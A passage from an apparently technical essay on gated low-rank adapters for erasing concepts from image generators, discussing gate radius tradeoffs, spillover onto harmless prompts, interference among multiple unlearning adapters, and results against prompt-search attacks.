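| "a golf club" | 0.8 | 0.73 | most of the adapter's effect reaches a neighbour |
| "the small dimpled ball on a tee" | 1.4 | 0.12 | the golf ball probably survives |
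| "a bowl of soup" | 3.0 | 0.00005 | unchanged in practice |

The gate works well against a constant shift. With the core left out, the correction is g(BAm + BAu), where m is the part that all activations share and u is the rest. For the prompt about a bowl of soup, the gate removes both terms. Because it suppresses constant shift, partial overlap and random cross-talk equally, its success does not show which of them damaged distant prompts.

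The remaining errors depend on where the boundary lies. Gong and colleagues split the difference between the actual gated core and an ideal one, C*, into two parts:

$$gC-YC^*=g(C-C^*)+(g-Y)C^*$$

Y is 1 for prompts that should activate the adapter and 0 for others. For a harmless prompt, the left side is gC, so the damage depends on how far the gate opens. For a target prompt that the gate misses, g is near 0 and the correction is absent, however good the adapter is. Spillover and incomplete suppression are therefore errors in classifying prompts. The gate relies on an imperfect similarity measure. If it groups a prompt for an anatomy textbook illustration with those for nude images, that prompt gets almost the full adapter, including any constant shift.

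Gong and colleagues varied the radius while suppressing violent images in Stable Diffusion. They evaluated images generated from everyday captions with the CLIP score and with FID, which is lower when a set of images is closer to a reference set.

| Share of target prompts used to set the radius | Images classed as unsafe (%) | FID on everyday captions | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
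| 90% | 6.8 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 24.1 | 25.3 |

The original generator had a CLIP score of 28.6. Widening the gate from 90 to 100 per cent increased the loss in this score from 0.7 to 3.3, while suppression improved only slightly. This is good evidence that the adapter harms everyday pictures when it is active. It also suggests that the gate stays partly open for some everyday captions, since the generator would reproduce the original picture almost exactly if the gate were closed. However, the gate also operates during training, so each radius may have produced a somewhat different adapter.

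The gate's overall contribution is harder to determine. Across seven kinds of unsafe content, the method's average CLIP score on everyday captions was 27.4, higher than that of any rival, including MACE (23.8) and ESD (25.0). But the comparison with a standard adapter covers only suppression, and Gong and colleagues do not test the finished adapter with its gate held open. Their training also includes a retain term on harmless rewrites of the unsafe prompts, which should protect close neighbours with or without a gate.

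The everyday captions provide little evidence about those neighbours. For violence, a useful test would include a boxing match, a surgical operation and a scene from a war museum, which might all fall inside the boundary.

Paraphrases are the other weak point. Gong and colleagues used three attack programs that search for prompts that restore the unsafe content. The most successful produced unsafe images 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the original generator. The method resisted the attacks better than most rivals, but the figures do not separate prompts the gate missed from prompts on which the adapter was active and failed.

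### Several adapters in one model

Deletion requests keep arriving, so a model may end up with several unlearning adapters. If they are all active, their corrections add up:

$$\Delta(x)=B_1A_1x+B_2A_2x$$

leaving out the scaling factors. Even if each adapter worked well alone, the second can disturb what the first does. Consider two rank-one adapters that each read their own target's direction, and let the two targets have a cosine of 0.6. The first target then gets its own correction plus 60 per cent of the other's. If both corrections point in the same direction, the total is 1.6 times the intended amount, and a neighbour with a cosine of 0.6 to both targets gets 1.2 where one adapter alone would have given 0.6. If the corrections point in opposite directions, only 0.4 remains and the first target may reappear. This could happen if one adapter turned dogs into cats and the other turned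 cats into dogs.

MACE gives a practical example of such interference. Adding up its hundred celebrity adapters damaged the model's images of the celebrities it was meant to keep far more than fusing the adapters with a preservation term did.

One possible remedy is to make the adapters orthogonal. Ronchetti describes a method for learning successive tasks that penalises overlap between the rows of different adapters, and Gong and colleagues cite DyME (2025), which uses orthogonal adapters to erase several concepts. However, adapters with orthogonal rows can still interfere. If the targets are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the first adapter's row is (1, 0), then an orthogonal row for the second adapter is (0, 1.25). The second adapter applies its full correction to its own target and none to the first target, but the first adapter still applies 60 per cent of its correction to the second target.

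Suppose two adapters have overlapping targets, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If their rows are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), each adapter gives 1 on its own target and 0 on the other, even though the rows are not orthogonal. The rows could be made orthogonal by adding directions that neither target uses, but the correction would then also affect other inputs that contain those directions. When targets overlap, it therefore matters more that each row is orthogonal to the other adapter's target than to the other adapter's row.

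Making the output directions orthogonal helps with constant shifts. Suppose that each of 100 adapters adds a vector of length 0.01 to every prompt, where a full correction has length 1. If the vectors all point the same way, their sum has length 1, which is enough to disturb the model's behaviour on every prompt, but if they are perpendicular it has length 0.1. The total shift still grows, but only with the square root of the number of adapters.

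Another option is to keep training one adapter as requests arrive. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues applied BLADE to four successive requests on the news benchmark, and its combined score for forgetting and retention stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. The strongest competing method's score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two requests. This suggests that a forgetting loss with a stopping point helps prevent damage from building up, although the combined score doesn't measure effects on concepts outside the retain set.

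Gong and colleagues instead train a single gated adapter for up to 50 people. Its rank rises only to 32, but its gate needs 30 clusters, and a prompt that falls inside any of them activates the adapter. If each cluster wrongly included 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts, the 30 together could include up to 15 per cent. The names to keep include Jimmy Carter and John F. Kennedy, and those to erase include Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, so the test contains some close neighbours. Gong and colleagues report that the adapter preserves knowledge of the retained people well overall, but an average over 50 names could hide much worse results for a few former presidents.
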